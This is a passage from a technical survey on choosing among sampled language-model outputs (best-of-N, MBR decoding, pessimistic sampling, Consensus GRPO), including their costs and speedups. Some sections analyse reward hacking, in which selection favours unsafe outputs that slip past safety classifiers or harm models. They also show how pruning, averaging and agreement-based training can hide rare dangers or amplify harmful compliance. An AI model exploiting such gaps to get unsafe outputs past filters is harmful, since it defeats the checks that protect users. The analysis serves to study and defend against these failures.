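In this experiment, an "unsafe" output is one that Llama Guard accepted and the HarmBench classifier flagged, so every recorded case of safety hacking is a disagreement between two classifiers. *HarmBench* (2024) reports that its classifier agrees with human labels 93.2% of the time, but *JailbreakBench* (2024) found that it agreed with experts on only 78.3% of a different set of 300 examples and flagged 26.8% of the harmless ones.

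Responses that have passed one filter are especially hard to label, because few of them are unsafe. Suppose 5% of the accepted responses are unsafe, and the classifier flags 90% of those and 5% of the safe ones. Just over half of its flags would then be false alarms.

Such classifiers can do poorly on difficult cases. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other safety classifiers did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to unmodified harmful requests and 58% on another's. These figures don't transfer directly to the experiment by Wachi and colleagues, because the responses were chosen after a judge had flagged them, not after a filter had accepted them.

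The label is more useful for comparisons than for measuring how often outputs are unsafe. Beaver and Skywork chose from the same labeled responses, so Beaver did select flagged responses more often, but the study has no human labels for the selected responses to show how many were harmful. If the classifier tends to flag detailed but harmless answers, and Beaver tends to select detailed answers, part of the increase from 9.1% to 13.4% could be false alarms.

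### Limiting how far ranking can go

Constrained pessimistic sampling applies the pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues to the outputs that pass the filter. It first clips the rewards to a range of width R, so that no single score can dominate. As before, a higher β keeps the result closer to the model's normal behavior. If κ is the share of accepted samples that are unsafe, then

P(unsafe output) ≤ κ + √((R/β) × κ × (1 − κ))

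This bound doesn't depend on N, so a larger pool can't push the risk above it. In the simulation, κ was 2.5%, R was 4 and β was 1, which gives a bound of 34%. The measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% for every pool size. The proof also implies a tighter bound in this case, because the rule can multiply an output's probability by at most 1 + R/β. That factor is 5 here, so the risk can't exceed 12.5%.

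Lowering β makes selection less cautious and weakens the protection against unsafe outputs. With 8,192 candidates, the unsafe rate rose from 1.5% at β = 1 to 15.2% at β = 0.02. No value of β removes the contamination, because even a random choice among accepted outputs is unsafe with probability κ.

With Skywork as the reward model, pessimistic sampling returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain ranking. Pessimistic sampling keeps the result close to a random choice among accepted responses, which was unsafe 9.1% of the time with a single candidate. This helps when the ranking favors unsafe responses, but Skywork's ranking favored safe ones, so limiting its influence lost part of the improvement. The method guarantees a limit on the damage from a bad ranking, but it doesn't guarantee a better result than constrained best-of-N for every reward model. A designer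 would need reliable safety labels to know whether a reward model's ranking favors safe or unsafe responses.

### What this implies for a harm weight

Wachi and colleagues studied a filter, not a score of the form benefit − w × harm, but an inference from their result suggests a limit on what the weight w can do. If the harm model wrongly estimates a hazard's harm as zero, the penalty w × harm is zero for every w. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

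| Answer | Benefit | True harm | Estimated harm | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Dangerous, hazard missed | 7 | 20 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 10 switches the choice from the careful answer to the dangerous one, because the penalty applies only to harm that the model detected. Once an answer with an estimated harm of zero wins, it also wins at every larger weight, since its score stays the same and no other answer's score can rise. The weight is effective against hazards that the model at least partly detects. If the model had estimated the dangerous answer's harm as 1, a twentieth of the true value, the careful answer would have won at both weights.

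The closest experimental evidence comes from simulated robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose up to 75 short movements at a time. A physics simulator with deliberate errors predicted the result of each, and the program chose the movement with the best score, weighting safety and task progress equally. The program chose some unsafe movements because their progress outweighed their predicted violation, which a larger safety weight could prevent. It chose others for which the simulator had predicted no violation.

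As the pool grew from 5 to 75 candidates, these missed violations rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. Discarding every movement with a predicted violation would not have prevented any of them because, as Khattar and colleagues point out, a movement with no predicted violation that ranks first under the weighted score also ranks first under that stricter rule.

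Selection still helped slightly on average. Across all tasks and types of simulator error, 10.3% of runs with a single candidate broke a safety rule, compared with 9.1% with 75 candidates. With an accurate simulator, 75 candidates lowered the rate to 4.5%, so the errors canceled most of the benefit. Khattar and colleagues also fitted the weights to data instead of choosing them. When the errors were in the predicted positions of objects, the fitted safety weight was zero, and the violation rate was 9.2%, compared with 8.5% with equal weights.

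Catching a hazard that the harm model missed requires information the model lacks, such as a table of known drug interactions or a second model's judgment. If a second model independently caught 90% of the unsafe outputs that the first one missed, ε in the two-output case would fall from 0.01 to about 0.001. But safety classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when three of the four classifiers misjudged a response, the fourth was usually much less accurate than normal, and in one case it was right only 17% of the time.

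## What it costs to compute, and how the cost is cut

Expected-utility selection has two costs: a language model has to write the candidates, and a utility function has to score them. For N samples that serve as both candidates and pseudo-references, Jinnai gives the total as roughly

cost = G × N + U × N²

where G is the cost of generating one output and U is the cost of one comparison. Doubling N doubles the first part and quadruples the second.

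Whether generating translations or comparing them takes longer depends on the models. Vamvas and Sennrich (2024), in *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation*, drew 1,024 translations per sentence from a small translation model. Generating them took about 5 seconds, and comparing them with the neural metric COMET took 23. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, drew 512 translations from language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Generation took 53.5 seconds on average and the COMET comparisons only 1.4, so even instant comparisons would have saved less than 3% of the time.

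### Counting the comparisons

Comparing each of 64 candidates with the other 63 takes 64 × 63 = 4,032 comparisons, or 4,096 if the program also compares each candidate with itself. If the utility is symmetric, each pair needs only one comparison, which halves the 4,032 to 2,016.

| Rule | Scores for 64 candidates | Scores for 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| MBR, asymmetric utility | 4,032 | 16,256 |
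| MBR, symmetric utility | 2,016 | 8,128 |
| Expected utility over five states | 320 | 640 |
| Best-of-N | 64 | 128 |

The state-based rule also needs a probability for each state, but only once per prompt.

Halving is often impossible because the utility is asymmetric. Sakai and colleagues point out that this is true of BLEU and COMET. They describe chrF as symmetric, but its usual setting gives recall more weight than precision, so swapping the two texts changes the score. Utilities that weigh harm are usually asymmetric too.

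The compute needed for one comparison also varies greatly between metrics. COMET converts each text into an embedding once, and comparing embeddings takes little compute. BLEURT and language-model judges process the two texts together, so they must run in full for every pair.

### Judges, waiting time and long outputs

Suppose a language-model judge compares the 64 candidates, each 500 tokens long, and also reads a 200-token prompt and 300 tokens of instructions each time. Judging every ordered pair means reading 1,500 tokens 4,032 times, or about 6 million tokens in all, while best-of-N with the same judge would read 64,000. If the judge explains each grade in 100 tokens, it also writes 403,200 tokens, more than twelve times the 32,000 in the candidates. Reading a token usually takes much less compute than writing one, but judging every pair still takes much more compute than generating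 the candidates.

The 64 samples don't depend on one another, so a provider with enough hardware can generate them all at once. The user then waits for the longest answer and for the scoring, while the provider still pays for 64 answers. Methods that work in rounds reduce the bill but do less of the work in parallel, because each round can start only after the previous one finishes.

Long reasoning increases generation's share of the total compute. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each 500-token answer, 64 candidates require 672,000 tokens, 21 times as many as without the reasoning. Scoring needn't take more compute, because the judge can ignore the reasoning and compare just the final answers.

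An agent, a system that takes a series of actions, repeats the whole procedure for each action. Choosing each of 20 actions from 64 candidates takes 1,280 proposals and 80,640 pairwise comparisons, and the agent has to see the result of one action before it chooses the next. Sampling 64 complete runs instead would need 64 copies of the environment, because an agent can't send 64 versions of an email and then pick the best. Using the full procedure only for actions that could do serious damage would take less computation, but the system would need a way to recognize those actions.

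### Dropping weak candidates early

Most early work on speed tried to avoid comparisons. Cheng and Vlachos (2023), in *Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Confidence-based Pruning*, start with rough estimates and spend more effort only on candidates that might still win. The program

1. scores every candidate against a few pseudo-references, 8 for COMET or 16 for the word-overlap metric chrF++;
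2. finds the current leader;
3. draws 500 random resamples of those pseudo-references and counts how often each candidate matches or beats the leader;
4. discards candidates that do so in no more than 1% of the resamples;
5. doubles the number of pseudo-references and repeats, until one candidate remains or the number reaches 256.

The resampling reuses existing scores, so it needs no new comparisons. On German-to-English translation with about 256 candidates, the method cut COMET comparisons from 65,082 to 3,831 and left the average score unchanged at 78.37. It chose the same translation as standard MBR decoding 85% of the time. Where the choices differed, bilingual readers preferred the standard method's translation in 48 cases and the pruned method's in 42, with 35 ties.

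Cutting the number of comparisons by a factor of seventeen reduced the total time for 100 sentences only from 398 to 211 seconds, because generating and encoding the texts took nearly as long as before. Beam search took 27 seconds.

Pruning can also fail when the pool is uneven. In *Centroid-Based Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues, 2024), pruning lowered the average COMET score from 86.7 to 85.1 on a pool of translations from nine models, but by only 0.1 on a pool from a single model.

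### Replacing many references with a few

Vamvas and Sennrich reduce the number of references instead. COMET represents each pseudo-reference as an embedding, so their program averages the embeddings and compares each candidate once with the result. For chrF, it averages the counts of short character sequences. With 1,024 candidates, this reduces the number of comparisons from about a million to 1,024.

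They also tested a two-stage version, which uses the averaged reference to select 20 candidates and then compares those 20 with every pseudo-reference. The table shows BLEURT scores and time per sentence with COMET as the utility, averaged over four translation directions.

| Method | Scoring time | Total time | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | – | 0.2 s | 73.17 |
| Standard MBR | 23.1 s | 27.9 s | 74.93 |
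| One averaged reference | 1.1 s | 5.9 s | 74.67 |
| Averaged reference, then 20 finalists | 1.5 s | 6.3 s | 74.87 |

Averaging lost about 15% of the improvement over beam search, and the two-stage version lost about 3%. Earlier work had used a metric that needed less compute for the first stage, but Vamvas and Sennrich found that the averaged reference predicted the translations selected with COMET much better than chrF did. Scoring was already fast with chrF as the utility, so averaging shortened the total time only from 5.2 to 4.9 seconds.

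Deguchi and colleagues keep more detail by sorting the references into 64 clusters and comparing each candidate with the center (centroid) of each cluster. With 1,024 candidates from one model, the comparisons and clustering together became 5.7 times faster, and the average COMET score fell from 82.2 to 82.1. The time from encoding to selection, which excludes generation, fell from 633 to 357 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.8 times. On the pool from nine models, using 64 centroids slightly improved the score, while using a single centroid lowered it by 0.5.

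Both methods need a metric that represents each reference separately, which excludes BLEURT and ordinary language-model judges. The methods also assume that a candidate's score against an average reference is close to its average score against the individual references. The two are equal only if the score is linear in the reference's representation.

For structured answers, the computation can sometimes be shortened without approximation. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* notes that for many structures the work grows in proportion to the number of samples rather than its square. If the answer is a set of items, a program only has to count how many samples contain each item. A harm weight changes the share of samples that must contain an item for it to be included, so it adds no work.

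These methods save little time when generating the candidates takes most of it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, confidence-based pruning and a method that estimates the table of comparisons from an eighth of its entries made the whole process at most 1.05 times as fast.

### Generating fewer candidates

Stopping generation early saves more computation. Chen and colleagues' method, QUIT, generates eight candidates at a time and records the best score after each batch. After every eight batches, or 64 candidates, it compares the highest and lowest of the last eight recorded scores. It stops if they differ by at most 0.001 and otherwise continues, up to a limit of 512 candidates.

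For MBR decoding, this cut the average time per text from 54.9 to 25.1 seconds. The speedup ranged from 1.5 to 2.7 across three models and two test sets, and most quality scores, all of them automatic, stayed close to the full method's. For best-of-N with a quality-estimation metric, the speedup was 3.4 to 4.1.

Stopping early sometimes improved the best-of-N translations. With the model Hy-MT2 on the 2024 test set, the score used for selection fell from 0.837 to 0.832, but chrF++ rose from 47.7 to 48.5, and a language-model judge found fewer or milder errors. These results are consistent with the larger pool containing more translations that the selection score overrated.

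A stable best score is only a rough sign that further sampling is useless. Its accuracy in ranking the risk of stopping was about 0.35 for MBR decoding and 0.16 for best-of-N, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) looked for better signs in *When is more search useful?*, using 1,024 translations of each of 960 sentences. With one translation model, 128 candidates gave about 60% of sentences at least 95% of the improvement available from 1,024. Translations of the other sentences kept improving with more candidates.

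The model's uncertainty while writing its first translation predicted how much a sentence would gain from more candidates, but was a poor predictor of how many it needed. For MBR decoding, the best guide was how much the existing candidates differed in meaning, which the comparison table already contains. When Garcia Gilabert and colleagues expanded only some pools from 8 to 256 candidates, choosing the most varied pools gave larger gains than choosing at random or by the stability of the best score. They did not measure whether this saves time overall, and in the main MBR experiments they used COMET both to select and to grade the translations.

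### Letting a reward model set the number of samples

Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, use a reward model to decide when to stop. Their rule averages a candidate's similarity to the samples, as MBR decoding does, but gives samples with higher rewards more weight. In their experiments, the weight of a sample with reward r, where the highest possible reward is 1, is proportional to

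exp((r − 1) / β)

This number is also the probability of accepting the sample as a draw from an ideal distribution that balances reward against closeness to the original model. The program adds up these probabilities and stops sampling when the sum reaches a target. With β = 0.1 and a target of 1, one solution with a reward of 1 is enough. Solutions with a reward of 0.9 count as 0.37 each, so the program needs three, and those with a reward of 0.8 count as 0.14 each, so it needs eight. A cap of ten times the target prevents endless sampling when rewards are very low.

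The experiments used MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with several pairs of language model and reward model. For the best-calibrated pair, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and its matching reward model, the program drew one sample for all but the hardest 15% of problems. When the average number of samples was small, this adaptive version was substantially more accurate than a version that drew the same number for every problem. With Phi-4, whose reward model was a poorer guide to difficulty, the adaptive version only matched the fixed one.

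The method did not estimate difficulty correctly on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, where Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues used a reward model trained on mathematics. The reward model gave low scores to nearly everything, so the program drew far too many samples. They also measured the reduction in samples, not in time. Their program drew samples one at a time, which can take longer than drawing a fixed number in parallel.

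If a reward model wrongly gave a dangerous answer a perfect score, the search would end after that one sample. The decoder would then have no other answer to compare it with, so no disagreement could reveal the error.

### Training the selection into the model

A developer can avoid most of the computation per answer by training the model to write what the decoder would have selected. In 2016, before this idea was used with MBR decoding, Kim and Rush trained a small translation model on a stronger model's beam search outputs so that the small model needed less search. Later researchers fine-tuned translation models on outputs chosen by MBR decoding, or trained them to prefer high-ranked outputs to low-ranked ones. Others did the same for instruction following.

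Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, use the MBR score itself as the reward in reinforcement learning. For each training prompt, the model writes a group of outputs, 32 for translation and 16 for summarization. The program scores each output by its average BLEURT similarity to the group and converts the score to

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

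Consensus GRPO trains the model by raising the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of the others. It needs no human translations or preference labels. After training, the model generates one answer, while the equivalent MBR decoder generates 32 and makes 1,024 comparisons.

The table shows COMET scores for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, averaged over translation from English into Japanese, Chinese and German. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation or by the length of the text.

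| Method | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.631 | 0.600 |
| Training on random rewards | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| MBR decoding, 32 samples | 0.751 | 0.670 |
| Fine-tuning on MBR outputs | 0.766 | 0.577 |
| Consensus GRPO | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| Consensus Dr. GRPO | 0.754 | 0.741 |

Consensus GRPO beat MBR decoding in three of the six combinations of model and language, and the variant did so in four. Training can surpass the decoder it imitates because it changes what the model generates, while the decoder only chooses among the original model's outputs. Plain fine-tuning on MBR outputs was the best method for Llama 3 but made Mistral worse.

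On one-sentence news summaries, Consensus GRPO raised Llama 3's ROUGE score from 0.362 to 0.410, compared with 0.365 for MBR decoding. Mistral reached 0.247 with either method, up from 0.231. Llama 3's gain is hard to interpret because the trained model scored slightly lower than MBR decoding on BLEURT, the utility that the training maximized. In a wider test, most models improved, but the two smallest Qwen2 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) clearly got worse. The study did not include human ratings.

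One test more directly concerned with harm used 500 Japanese questions designed to reveal social bias, for which the correct answer is often that the information given doesn't settle the matter. Consensus GRPO raised Mistral's accuracy from 26.8% to 34.4% and Llama 3's from 42.6% to 49.0%. MBR decoding reached 31.0% with Mistral and 48.0% with Llama 3. The utility was still textual similarity, so training helped only to the extent that unbiased answers agreed with the other samples.

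Ichihara and colleagues estimate that training a model for summarization takes less time than MBR decoding once there are more than about 1,300 articles to summarize. Training took around five hours on one graphics processor, including evaluation, while MBR decoding needed two hours for every 500 articles. A popular service would soon pass 1,300 articles, but the model has to be retrained whenever the utility changes, even if only the harm weight does. A decoder could vary that weight from one use to the next. A model that takes its level of caution as an input, like the one Liu and colleagues trained for different risk levels, would keep some of this flexibility.

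When agreement is the reward, training can also magnify the errors it builds into the model. In the earlier example where 70% of the samples comply with a harmful request, harmful answers agree with more of the group, so they get an advantage of about +0.65 and refusals get about −1.53. Each update makes refusals rarer, so they are even less similar to the next group. The experiments included no penalty for moving away from the original model, so nothing in the objective would have counteracted this.

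The model's samples also became more alike during training, at least in the translation tests. If this also happens where the model is wrong, agreement among the samples becomes a less reliable guide to when the model should abstain.

The method has weaker theoretical support when the utility is asymmetric. Ichihara and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the average update points toward higher expected utility. Their proof treats the distribution of references as fixed, although in training the references come from the changing model. Accounting for that change only doubles the gradient if the utility is symmetric, but adds a different term if it is asymmetric, so the update may no longer follow the gradient of the stated objective.

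### Savings that can hide a rare danger

All the speedups measured above come from utilities that measure quality, where missing a few references hardly matters. Suppose that 5% of the pseudo-references describe a danger. A plain answer has a utility of 1 normally and −30 if the danger is real, while an answer with a warning always has a utility of 0.5. The plain answer's expected utility is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55, so the decoder should return the answer with the warning.

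Confidence-based pruning would usually get this wrong. The chance that none of the first eight references mentions the danger is 0.95⁸, or 66%. When none does, the plain answer beats the cautioned one in every resample, because resampling only draws from those eight. The cautioned answer then appears certain to lose, and the program discards it permanently. Standard MBR decoding with 256 references would almost never make this mistake.

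Starting with 64 references would reduce the chance of missing the danger to 4%. With 256 candidates, the first round would take 16,384 comparisons, a quarter of the full number. If a danger appears only once in a thousand references, no first round of practical size would reliably include it.

Averaging the references can hide a danger that is present in the samples. For example, a utility might assign each reference a danger level between 0 and 1 and apply the penalty when the level is above 0.5. The individual references have levels of 0 or 1, but their average is 0.05, so the plain answer gets no penalty and scores 1. Conditional value at risk also can't be calculated from a single averaged reference, because it needs separate cases from which to take the worst.

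Clusters are safer if the dangerous references form their own group, but Deguchi and colleagues give every centroid equal weight. If the dangerous 5% became one of 64 clusters, its weight would fall to 1.6%, and the plain answer's expected utility would rise to 0.52, just enough for it to be chosen. Weighting each centroid by its cluster's size would correct this, unless the embeddings put "safe to combine" and "not safe to combine" in the same cluster.

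Filtering with a low-compute scorer is valid only if the scorer keeps the safe candidates. A fluency metric might remove an awkwardly worded warning before the harm model scores it, so a designer could exempt refusals and cautioned answers from the first stage. Early stopping is less risky for best-of-N than for MBR decoding, provided that the scorer's information about the danger doesn't come from the samples. Drawing fewer samples then reduces the number of alternatives but loses no information about the danger.

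The state-based rule avoids most of these problems because a rare danger stays in the calculation however few samples the decoder draws, unless the designer removes it to save work, for example by using a conformal set that might exclude it. The rule also allows pruning that makes no errors. In the example, the dangerous state contributes −1.5 to the plain answer's expected utility. No utility exceeds 1, so the remaining 95% of the probability can add at most 0.95, and the plain answer can't score above −0.55. If the program scores the dangerous state first, it can discard the plain answer after one evaluation instead of five.
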